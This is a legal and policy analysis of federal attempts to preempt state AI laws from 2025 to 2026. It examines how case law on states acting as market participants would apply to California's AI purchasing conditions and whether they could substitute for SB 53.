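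The moratorium applied to laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI and spared laws that facilitate it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A state rule that helped departments buy AI faster would have fit that exception. California's 2024 rule that disqualified bidders for failing to disclose GenAI would have been harder to defend, although the state could have argued that turning down a supplier as a customer isn't regulation.

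Negotiators shortened the ban to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, attributes the result to how sponsors had to write the ban to meet the rules of reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget measures by simple majority. It does not think almost all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz promised to bring the proposal back and included it in a legislative framework he released that September.

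### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) describes it as part of a series of actions that began when he revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025.

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot cancel a state statute by itself. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the order can put pressure on states through lawsuits, federal money, agency rules and a proposal to Congress. The table lists the order's main parts, taken from the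 Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Exception for state purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days | None |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days | None |
| 5 | Secretary of Commerce and other agencies | Bar listed states from some broadband money and consider similar conditions on other grants | 90 days for the broadband notice | None |
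| 6 | Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | None |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission | Explain when existing consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | 90 days | None |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a proposal for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws | None | Yes |

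The task force can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The state would keep its law unless a court agreed.

Commerce's list must include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that require developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, including the First Amendment. As an example of the first kind, the order's preamble cites a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it claims might force models to produce false results. The second kind more obviously threatens SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, which rely heavily on published frameworks and incident reports. The disclosure standard in section 6 could affect the same publication and reporting duties.

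The funding conditions could work without a court ruling. Listed states would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, as far as federal law allows. For other discretionary grants, agencies must consider whether they can require a state either to have no conflicting AI law or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while it receives the money. A state that signed would keep its statute, but developers would have little reason to obey it.

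Whether this worked would depend on how much a state needed the grant and whether the agency had legal authority to attach the condition. The order directs agencies to determine whether they have that authority, but it can't give it to them.

The administration continued its campaign in July 2026, when it published a proposal against state AI laws on ideological grounds that again singled out Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Colorado's replacement is less onerous and friendlier to business, but it is unclear how much federal pressure contributed to the change.

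### Federal action in court

The Justice Department can oppose a state law without suing the state. In August 2026 it supported a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of real people into sexual images. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

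Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in someone else's lawsuit. Filing one takes the department much less work than bringing its own case, and companies have plenty of reasons to sue first.

The Minnesota filing matters for purchasing because California's N-5-26 asks officials to consider a certification on the same subject. The filing shows the administration is willing to side with a developer even where regulation has strong public support.

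Colorado's law also led to a court fight, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats as the test case. It is unclear whether the federal government has gone to court over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. All three are plausible targets under the December order, but a challenge to them would differ from one to Colorado's law because the frontier laws do not prescribe what a model outputs. The government would probably have to rely on arguments about compelled speech or interstate commerce.

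A newer Justice Department task force instead coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### The White House framework and the June draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House gave Congress a legislative framework. The White House argued that federal law should override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. States could also still decide how to use AI themselves, in areas such as policing and public education, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

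A framework has no legal force, and Congress needed a bill that members of both parties could support. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed officials. Unlike the moratorium, their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would replace state duties with federal ones.

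Under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, large frontier developers would publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed independent verification organizations to check them. In return, states would lose their power over AI development for three years. The draft would spare laws of general application, common law remedies and laws on AI use or deployment, according to the sponsors' summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

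The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" model development, so the definition of development was important. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, quotes it in *Congress Should Do Something*, a Lawfare article (Bullock, 2026). The definition covers everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

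Some commentators thought this would affect only the three frontier laws. Bullock disagrees and expects courts to look at what a law does as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which concerned a California ban on selling meat from animals that could not stand or walk before slaughter. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouse operations. The Supreme Court rejected the sales ban because it worked "as a command to slaughterhouses" and because allowing it would have let any state avoid preemption by regulating sales.

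On that reading, the draft would also have overridden Texas's TRAIGA, California's AB 2013 on training data and Colorado's new AI law. It might have overridden some child safety laws for chatbots too, if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise expected the effect to be greatest for frontier laws but uncertain for laws that mix development and deployment.

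Bullock considers the draft's safety provisions the best proposed at the federal level, partly because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules that no state agency has the capacity to write. He still thinks the draft as written would have done more harm than good, mainly because it would have blocked laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable. GovOps's November recommendations are a good example of the kind of measures he had in mind, since they go well beyond SB 53.

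### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026) presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later progress.

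The bill no longer overrides every state law on AI development. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk or serious safety events: what developers disclose, how outsiders audit or verify their work, and what incidents they report. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the kind of laws the clause targets. A state might argue that duties it has already enacted are not "new", but the summary would make that argument difficult.

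In several ways the federal replacement is stronger than what it would displace:

- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would undergo an annual independent audit.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also retain a verification organization to assess whether their safeguards are adequate.
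- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 leaves to each company.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could help enforce them.

The bill would also count losing control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. That would probably include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover.

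States would lose less under this bill than under the June draft. Three of GovOps's November proposals, for baseline safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and a cap on recursive self-improvement, do not clearly fall within the bill's three subjects, though its proposal for mandatory outside verification does. A company could still argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal emergency power, so California could not be sure that all three would survive preemption.

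### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The FRONTIER Act and other pending bills expire when the current Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The result makes a broad ban on state AI laws much less likely. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, and the House Democrats' AI commission had complained that the June draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Democrats could write a federal minimum that lets states go further, which would leave SB 53 in place and allow California to adopt GovOps's recommendations. But Trump can veto such a bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

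Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. The FRONTIER Act is a reasonable starting point for a compromise because it already has sponsors from both parties, although Democrats now have less reason to give up state laws in exchange for it.

The elections do not change the December order. Trump can send lawyers into court and order a review of grant conditions without Congress, and his administration may rely on those tools more now that a preemption statute is less likely. This makes the limits of the order's purchasing exception more important to state purchasing officials.

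### What the December order protects

Section 8 of the order bars the White House advisers from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on "State government procurement and use of AI". The bar also covers other subjects, including child safety and most rules on data centers.

This exception limits only what the advisers may recommend, so Congress can still pass a bill that overrides state purchasing rules. It also covers only "otherwise lawful" rules, so it doesn't protect a purchasing rule that already violates the Constitution or a federal statute.

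The exception also doesn't appear in the sections on lawsuits, the Commerce list or funding. So the task force could challenge a state purchasing statute, and an agency could treat one as a reason to attach conditions to a grant. This supports Cleary Gottlieb's warning that opponents might attack California's vendor requirements as "onerous".

The order targets "State AI laws" without defining them, so a state could argue that a contract clause is not a law. Texas's S.B. 1964 clearly is a law, because the Legislature enacted it. California's vendor rules are mostly in manuals and contract terms, which may be harder to put on a list of laws. N-5-26 is somewhere in between, because it is a formal order but so far only calls for recommendations from officials.

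Federal officials may also be more reluctant to challenge a state's AI purchasing rules than a law like SB 53, because the federal government sets conditions as a customer too. Its agencies require AI vendors to meet "unbiased AI" principles, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused contract terms. These practices don't give states a legal defense, though.

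### Would the exceptions cover a condition on the developer?

The wording of each proposal matters most when a state sets conditions on more than the product it is buying. Suppose the benefits department adds two conditions to the contract for its phone assistant. An accuracy condition requires the assistant to pass a test on sample cases before launch. An audit condition requires the frontier developer behind the assistant to have an independent body check how the developer manages catastrophic risk across all its models.

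The accuracy condition would probably survive every proposal made since the 2025 moratorium, because it concerns how the state uses a particular system. The audit condition is much less likely to survive them.

The proposal described in the December order would protect state laws "relating to" procurement. Bullock notes that in preemption law this phrase can cover anything connected to the subject. The audit condition is connected to procurement because it determines which products the department may buy. If Congress copied these words into a statute, the state would have a good argument that both conditions are protected.

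The March framework would let states decide how they use AI themselves, which clearly covers the accuracy condition. The audit condition is less clearly covered because it affects both what the state uses and how a company develops models for everyone. The framework would keep states from regulating AI development.

The June draft would have been riskier. The sponsors' summary lists no exception for purchasing, so a state would have had to rely on the exception for use and deployment. The audit condition would not have fit that exception well, because the audit would examine what a developer does before it releases a model. The state could have argued that a contract term is not a "law or regulation". It could also have distinguished *Harris*, in which California tried to control everyone's sales of meat, because a condition on a department's own purchases leaves other customers free to buy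 what they like.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest purchasing exception. Its ban applies to state laws, regulations and any "order, or other requirement", a phrase that might include contract terms. An independent audit of catastrophic risk is one of the three subjects the ban covers, so without the exception the audit condition would be at serious risk of preemption.

The text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) preserves state requirements "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments". A separate paragraph, on regulating AI use and deployment, protects state rules only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release. The purchasing paragraph has no such limit, so a court could reasonably infer that the drafters meant to let states set conditions on developers when buying AI systems.

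A developer would reply that a requirement to audit all its models does not govern the state's procurement of one phone assistant. "Governing" is narrower than "relating to", and a court might decide that the state is using a small purchase to regulate the whole company. The outcome would depend partly on how courts distinguish buying from regulating. The developer's argument would be weaker if the audit covered only the model behind the assistant.

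| Proposal | Wording that could protect purchasing | Accuracy test for the product | Audit of the developer's whole conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Laws that facilitate AI | Uncertain | Uncertain, and harder to defend |
| December 2025 order, lawsuits and funding | None | No express protection | No express protection |
| December 2025 order, proposal to Congress | Otherwise lawful laws relating to "State government procurement and use of AI" | Protected | Probably protected |
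| White House framework, March 2026 | States' decisions about their own use of AI | Protected | Uncertain |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on use or deployment | Probably protected | Doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Requirements "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments" | Protected | Probably protected, but open to challenge |

Many purchasing conditions would not need the FRONTIER Act's exception. The certifications in N-5-26 cover illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights, which are outside the bill's three subjects unless the state connects them to catastrophic risk. Rules that apply to all contractors, such as a ban on companies that have committed fraud, should also survive as generally applicable laws. But Bullock has found little agreement on what "generally applicable" means, except that such laws do not single out AI. California's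 GenAI disclosure rules may not qualify because they apply specifically to AI.

Cities are less clearly protected. The FRONTIER Act bars states and their political subdivisions from regulating the three subjects, but its purchasing exception refers only to buying and use "by State governments". A court might read that phrase to include local governments, since states create them. Read literally, though, the Act would let California require an audited model for its phone line but not let San José do the same, even if both bought the same assistant from the same reseller.

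## When would a court treat a purchasing condition as regulation?

A court would probably treat a purchasing condition as regulation if it controls what a vendor does outside the state's own purchase, especially if the aim is to enforce a general policy. Under the market participant doctrine, a state acting as an ordinary buyer or seller escapes some limits that apply when it regulates. California could therefore require the benefits department's phone assistant to pass a security test, as a bank could when buying its own assistant. The state would have more trouble requiring the developer behind the assistant to follow safety rules on every model it trains.

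A purchasing condition that counts as regulation isn't automatically unlawful, but it loses the doctrine's protection and has to survive the same legal challenges as a statute like SB 53.

### Cement, timber and the commerce clause

The Constitution's commerce clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts also read it to bar states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. The market participant doctrine began as an exception to this rule.

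*Reeves, Inc. v. Stake* (1980), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a cement plant that South Dakota had owned for more than 50 years. Reeves, a Wyoming concrete company, had bought about 95% of its cement from the plant since 1958. When cement ran short in 1978, the plant served South Dakotans first, and Reeves had to cut its production by 76%. The Court upheld the policy 5–4. A private company may choose its customers, and the majority found no sign that the Constitution denies states the same freedom when they trade. The Commerce Clause mainly targets state taxes and regulations that obstruct private trade.

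The Court described this freedom as applying "in the absence of congressional action". A state can therefore rely on *Reeves* against a commerce clause challenge, but the case doesn't settle what happens once Congress has passed a law on the subject.

Four years later, in *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), the Court considered whether Alaska could require buyers of state timber to partly process it in Alaska before shipping it out. The state had offered about 49 million board-feet on that condition, at a reduced price. A company that exported unprocessed logs, mostly to Japan, sued. Four justices concluded that Alaska was using its position as a seller of timber to control timber processing, a market it was not in. When a state participates in a market, they wrote, its conditions may not have a "substantial regulatory effect outside of that particular market". They reasoned that a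 seller has little interest in what buyers do with goods after paying for them, and that restricting buyers' later business interferes more with trade than choosing whom to sell to.

The four justices contrasted this with a Boston case from the year before, in which the Supreme Court upheld a mayor's order that city residents make up at least half the workforce on construction projects the city funded. Those workers were, in effect, working for the city. The four justices noted that if a contract could include any term at all, Boston could have imposed its hiring rule on every project of any employer that did business with it. A purchasing clause that covers every model a developer trains raises the same problem.

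Only four justices joined this part of the *South-Central* opinion, so it is weaker authority than it looks. Two others wanted a lower court to consider the question first. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, called the distinction "artificial and unconvincing", since Alaska could have achieved the same result by subsidizing local mills or selling only to companies that ran them. A state buying AI could make a similar argument. If it may choose a developer because the developer already audits all its models, it is fairly hard to explain why it may not ask for those audits in the contract.

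The commerce clause may not be the main danger for AI conditions, because they usually don't favor local companies. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A safety condition that treats all vendors alike would have a reasonable chance of surviving a commerce clause challenge even if a court called it regulation.

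### Three cases about labor law

Preemption is a greater danger. The most important cases concern the National Labor Relations Act, which governs dealings between unions and employers. A federal board enforces the Act.

Wisconsin barred companies from state contracts for three years if they had violated the National Labor Relations Act three times within five years. It barred Gould Inc. because of four orders against divisions that were outside Wisconsin and that Gould no longer owned. The state also refused to buy other companies' products containing Gould components. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986).

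Congress had given enforcement to the federal board, and Wisconsin added its own punishment. The state admitted it wanted to deter labor violations, and the Court could see no other purpose in a rule that excluded companies automatically. The Court called the scheme "tantamount to regulation". Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its money, but the Court thought this made no real difference. At least four other states had passed similar laws, and each one further reduced the board's control.

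In *Gould*, the Court also held that a state rule can satisfy the commerce clause and still be preempted. Federal law can bar a state from boycotting a supplier that breaks labor law, even though a private company may do so. The Court left some room for purchasing policies that barely affect the federal scheme, reflect strong local interests or deal with matters Congress left to the states.

The state won in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually known as *Boston Harbor*. A federal court had ordered a Massachusetts agency to clean up the harbor, at an expected cost of $6.1 billion over ten years, with no allowance for delays from strikes. The agency's project manager negotiated an agreement with the construction unions that included a ten-year promise not to strike, and every contractor and subcontractor on the project had to accept the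 agreement. Nonunion builders sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. Preemption under the National Labor Relations Act applies to state regulation, but the agency was acting as the owner of a construction project. A private owner could have made the same agreement to keep the work on schedule.

The Court explained the difference with an example about taxis. Los Angeles could not make a taxi company's license depend on settling a strike. But if the city bought rides for its own employees and the strike seriously disrupted that service, the city might well be free to warn the company that it would hire someone else.

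California lost the third case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), by seven votes to two. A state law, AB 1889, barred employers from using certain state money to "assist, promote, or deter union organizing". Congress had deliberately left employers free to argue about unions, so California could not have banned such speech directly. The Court held that the state could not restrict it through spending conditions either.

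Several features of AB 1889 counted against California. The law was not "specifically tailored to one particular job", and its preamble announced a general labor policy. It also made an exception for some spending that helped unions. Employers had to keep records proving they had not used state money, and violators owed the amount misspent plus a penalty of twice that amount. The Court thought these burdens would discourage employers from speaking even with their own money.

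*Brown* involved grants and payments under state programs. A lower court had found that the challengers could not contest the provisions on state contractors, so the Supreme Court did not rule on those provisions. A term in an ordinary purchase contract might be easier to defend, although *Gould* shows that it could still fail.

### Clean vehicles in Los Angeles

California's best precedent is *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2007), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2000, the district, which is the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area, adopted six rules that required operators of larger vehicle fleets to choose cleaner street sweepers, garbage trucks, buses and other vehicles. Some rules applied to private companies as well as public bodies.

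The federal Clean Air Act bars states from adopting "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles, unless California gets a waiver. In 2004 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the fleet rules escaped this ban simply because they applied to buyers instead of manufacturers. It sent the case back without deciding which rules could stand. The Ninth Circuit then held that the act did not override the rules for state and local governments' own vehicles, and left the rules for private fleets for a lower court to consider separately.

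The Ninth Circuit accepts a state's action as that of a market participant in either of two situations:

- The action essentially serves the government's interest in efficiently getting the goods and services it needs, judged by what private buyers do in similar circumstances.
- The action is so narrow that its main goal does not appear to be encouraging a general policy.

The manufacturers objected that the agency wanted to reduce air pollution, not to buy efficiently. The court replied, "Efficient does not merely mean cheap." Private buyers care about things other than price. FedEx and UPS, for example, had chosen to introduce cleaner vehicles. A state may therefore pursue a policy goal, as long as it does so by deciding what to buy. This reasoning helps a state defend AI safety conditions, but the state would be wise to collect examples of private customers who ask for similar terms.

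The court also protected purchases by local governments, even though a regional agency had told them what to buy. San José could therefore cite the decision if Congress preempted state AI rules without mentioning local purchasing.

The test comes from an earlier stage of the AB 1889 litigation. The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit a year later, but the reversal probably didn't undermine the test, because both courts agreed that California had acted as a regulator. They disagreed about whether federal labor law still allowed the rule.

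How much protection a state gets depends on the federal statute. The Ninth Circuit described the doctrine as a presumption about what Congress intended and stressed that the Clean Air Act leaves primary responsibility for air pollution to the states. A federal AI law meant to end a patchwork of state rules might give states less protection. An express purchasing exception would usually help a state, although a developer could argue that Congress meant to protect only what the exception covers.

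Congress can probably remove the protection altogether if it does so clearly. Hartley (2002), a law professor, argues that the Constitution itself requires the freedom recognized in *Boston Harbor*, which would limit what Congress could take away. The Ninth Circuit left open whether parts of the doctrine have a constitutional basis, but it noted that Congress was free to amend the Clean Air Act to cover state purchases.

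### Massachusetts and Burma

States have also used purchasing to influence events unrelated to their contracts. In 1996, Massachusetts generally barred state bodies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, to protest human rights abuses by the military government there. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2006), exceptions let some of these companies bid, but with a 10% penalty. Japan and the European Union challenged the law at the World Trade Organization, as the American Society of International Law's *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law* recounts.

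Congress adopted its own sanctions on Burma three months after Massachusetts passed its law. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal sanctions preempted the state law. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000) explains that the two laws covered many, but not all, of the same issues and that the federal law was more flexible. The Court did not decide whether states may ever use purchasing to express views on foreign policy.

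The Burma law was struck down even though the state passed it before Congress acted, so California could not protect an AI purchasing rule just by adopting it first. The closest AI equivalent would be a ban on buying from developers that sell models to a particular foreign government. That ban would have little to do with how well a phone assistant works, and it could interfere with federal sanctions or export controls. A condition on the assistant's accuracy would not raise this problem.

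### A working test and a limit on speech

For most AI conditions, the outcome under these cases depends on whether the condition serves the state's interest in what it buys and whether its scope is limited to that purchase. If both are true, a court should normally treat the state as a buyer, and if neither is true, the condition is probably regulation. Either one alone can satisfy the Ninth Circuit's test, but *Brown* suggests that a careful state should try to meet both.

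Officials' statements about a condition can affect how a court treats it. In *Gould* and *Brown*, the states' declared goals helped the challengers, whereas the Ninth Circuit was willing to accept a broad environmental goal because the agency pursued it through its own purchases. Newsom's office announced N-5-26 as a response to Trump rolling back protections. A developer could quote that announcement to argue that any resulting certification was a general AI policy. California would have a better answer if each solicitation explained why the department needed the certification for that product.

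The First Amendment sets a separate limit, which applies even if Congress never passes an AI law. The leading case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded private groups to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would make it harder to work with people at high risk of infection. The Supreme Court struck down the condition 6–2. It held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded program.

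That case involved federal grants, and courts could treat an ordinary purchase somewhat differently. But contractors still have First Amendment rights, as shown by the ruling that Pentagon officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. California can ask a vendor to describe its safeguards accurately. The state's legal position would be much weaker if it required a vendor to declare support for stricter AI laws, or to stop a chatbot the vendor sells to the public from expressing lawful opinions.

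### Three clauses for the phone assistant

Suppose the benefits department wants to add a safety clause to its contract for the phone assistant. It could choose among three versions, each covering more of the developer's business than the last.

| Clause | Does it serve the state's interest in the assistant? | Is it confined to the purchase? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor must have the delivered assistant tested for security | Yes, because the assistant opens callers' case files | Yes | Buying |
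| The vendor must supply the developer's safety framework | Probably, if staff use it to judge the model | Mostly, if the framework already exists | Probably buying |
| The developer must follow specified safety rules on every model it trains | Only partly | No | Probably regulation |

The security test is easy to defend because a private company with confidential customer records would want one too, and the clause doesn't cover the developer's other products. The department could even require tests for problems that also concern frontier regulators, such as an outsider making the assistant run a cyberattack, but it should describe those tests as checks on the system it is buying.

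Whether a court would treat the disclosure clause as regulation depends more on the clause's details. If SB 53 already makes the developer publish its framework, the department is only asking for a copy. The department could use the framework to decide whether the developer is likely to keep the model secure throughout the contract. A clause that made a developer write a new framework for all its models would look more like regulation, particularly if the state had no plan to read it. The First Amendment risk is fairly low if the department asks only for facts and existing policies, but a developer could object to a clause that made it take a position on disputed questions about AI risk.

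The third clause would cover models that the state may never buy and that the developer may never release. This resembles the example in *South-Central* of a city that imposes its hiring rule on all of its contractors' projects. If Congress had passed a frontier law with safety rules, the developer could also cite *Gould* and argue that California was adding a second set of penalties.

California would still have a reasonable argument. A developer usually protects the weights of all its models with the same security team and systems, so poor practices elsewhere in the company could affect the phone assistant. Large private customers also sometimes set standards for how their suppliers operate. A court might accept a narrower clause that covered the model behind the assistant, any later version the department would receive, and the systems that store them. To narrow the clause, California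 would most need to remove the reference to "every model it trains."

### Can California exclude companies that violate rights?

Ropes & Gray suggests that N-5-26 may withstand preemption better than a general mandate because it relies on the state's traditional authority over procurement. That is a good argument for conditions on a product, but under *Gould*, it may not protect the order's proposal to exclude companies that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

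The proposal looks a lot like Wisconsin's law. Under both, a court ruling about a company's past conduct excludes it from state contracts, even if the conduct had nothing to do with those contracts. If California also refused to buy products built on an excluded developer's model, that would resemble Wisconsin's refusal to buy products with Gould components.

But *Gould* rested on a federal labor statute that gives one board control over enforcement. AI may have no equivalent, since no federal AI agency has exclusive power to punish developers and many privacy and civil rights laws leave states a role. If a court found that a developer had broken California's privacy law, a purchasing condition based on that finding would add a consequence for violating the state's own rule.

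The answer could depend on the law behind each ruling. A company excluded for violating a federal statute that only a federal agency can enforce could use *Gould* to challenge the exclusion. A future federal AI law could create the same problem across the whole field, unless it protected state purchasing. Cleary Gottlieb also expects friction where California excludes a company over conduct that the Trump administration considers lawful. That political conflict would amount to preemption only if a valid federal law protected the conduct or left no room for the state's rule.

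GovOps could reduce the risk by not excluding companies automatically. Officials could consider how recent the violation was, whether the company had fixed the problem, and whether the violation made it unsuitable for the particular contract. A court would more readily see this as a buyer's judgment about reliability. Wisconsin excluded Gould for violations by divisions the company no longer owned, which made the exclusion look like punishment.

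### Net neutrality, the closest precedent

States have already tried both purchasing rules and a statute after the federal government withdrew protections for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike. In December 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed rules that had stopped providers from blocking or slowing lawful content, or charging websites for faster delivery. The repeal order also barred states from adopting similar rules.

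Montana responded first, in January 2018, when its governor required providers to follow net neutrality principles to receive state contracts starting that July. The order covered how a provider treated any consumer in Montana, including households with no connection to the state's contract. The governors of New York, New Jersey, Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont issued similar orders. Oregon and Vermont also passed purchasing statutes, and Vermont's required providers to certify that they followed net neutrality in the state.

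These conditions did not fit easily within the market participant doctrine. A state office has a clear interest in an internet connection that doesn't block websites, but much less interest in how its provider treats household customers. The conditions resembled the third clause for the phone assistant, although they applied only within the state.

California's 2018 statute, SB 822, regulated internet providers directly, whether or not they sold anything to the state. Its author, Scott Wiener, later wrote SB 53. The Justice Department sued on September 30, the day the governor signed SB 822, and trade groups for the providers sued a few days later.

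The trade groups also sued Vermont that October over both its executive order and its purchasing statute. They argued that the state was using contracts to regulate what the FCC had deregulated. They did not bring a similar case against Montana. California and Vermont agreed not to enforce their rules while a separate challenge to the FCC's repeal continued.

The D.C. Circuit decided that challenge, *Mozilla v. FCC*, in October 2019. It upheld most of the repeal but struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had given up the legal authority it once used to regulate broadband, and the court found no other authority for the ban.

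The Justice Department dropped its case against California in February 2021. A federal judge refused to block SB 822 later that month, the Ninth Circuit agreed in January 2022, and the trade groups dropped their lawsuit that May. California won because the FCC lacked the power to override SB 822, so the state never needed to claim that it was acting as a buyer. No appeals court ruled in the Vermont case on whether the state's purchasing conditions were regulation.

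California's statute had a clearer effect on providers than purchasing conditions did. In March 2021, AT&T announced that it would end "sponsored data", which let companies pay to keep their content from counting against customers' data limits. It blamed California's law and ended the program nationwide because it did not think it could separate California's traffic from the rest. No provider is known to have made a similar change because of a purchasing condition. Large providers had already promised not to block or slow lawful content, so it is hard to tell whether Montana's order changed anything.

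The FCC's defeat in *Mozilla* also matters for the AI disclosure standard that Trump's December 2025 order told it to consider, because the FCC would again have to show that Congress had given it authority to override state laws. But if Congress itself overrode state frontier laws, *Mozilla* would not help California. The state would have to rely on any purchasing exception in the new law and on how closely each condition was tied to what it was buying.

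## Could purchasing stand in for a frontier law that was overridden?

Purchasing could replace only part of SB 53. If a federal act voided the statute but spared state purchasing, California could still require safety documents and incident reports for the models it buys. It would lose most of its information about models that developers use only in-house, and a developer could avoid every condition by not selling to the state.

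Under the text in AGORA, SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", so any preempted duties would lapse without a vote by the Legislature. How much California would then need to replace depends on what Congress enacted. The FRONTIER Act would create federal duties that are mostly stronger than California's, and departments could ask vendors for copies of the documents required under federal law. The comparison below assumes that Congress creates no replacement, as in the 2025 moratorium.

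### SB 53's duties, one at a time

A contract could recreate the published safety framework fairly well for developers whose models the state buys. The benefits department could require its reseller to supply the framework of the developer behind the phone assistant and to pass on any changes within 30 days. The framework would probably still exist without the law, because the Legislature found in 2025 that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. But it also found that not all of them reported consistently, and a developer with no state customers could stop publishing. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework for all its frontier models, while a contract requirement is legally safe only for the model the state is buying.

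The transparency report is the easiest duty to recreate, since the department could refuse to launch the assistant until it had a report on the underlying model. But SB 53 requires developers to publish the report by the day they release a model, and a department might not ask for it until months later. The statute also bans misleading statements to anyone about catastrophic risk, while a contract would cover only what the vendor tells the state.

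The state would still get incident reports about the models it uses, but not about any others, and the duty to report would normally end with the contract.

The summary of risks from internal use would almost disappear. It covers models that the developer may never sell, so a department buying AI to run a phone line would struggle to justify requiring it. A developer might voluntarily send a summary to Cal OES, but could stop whenever the results became embarrassing.

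A contract is also a poor substitute for whistleblower protection. SB 53 lets covered employees who suffer retaliation seek a quick court order to stop it and recover attorney's fees if they win. A vendor could promise the state not to retaliate, but the employee is not a party to the contract and might be unable to enforce it. If only the reseller signed, the promise would protect the reseller's staff, not the developer's.

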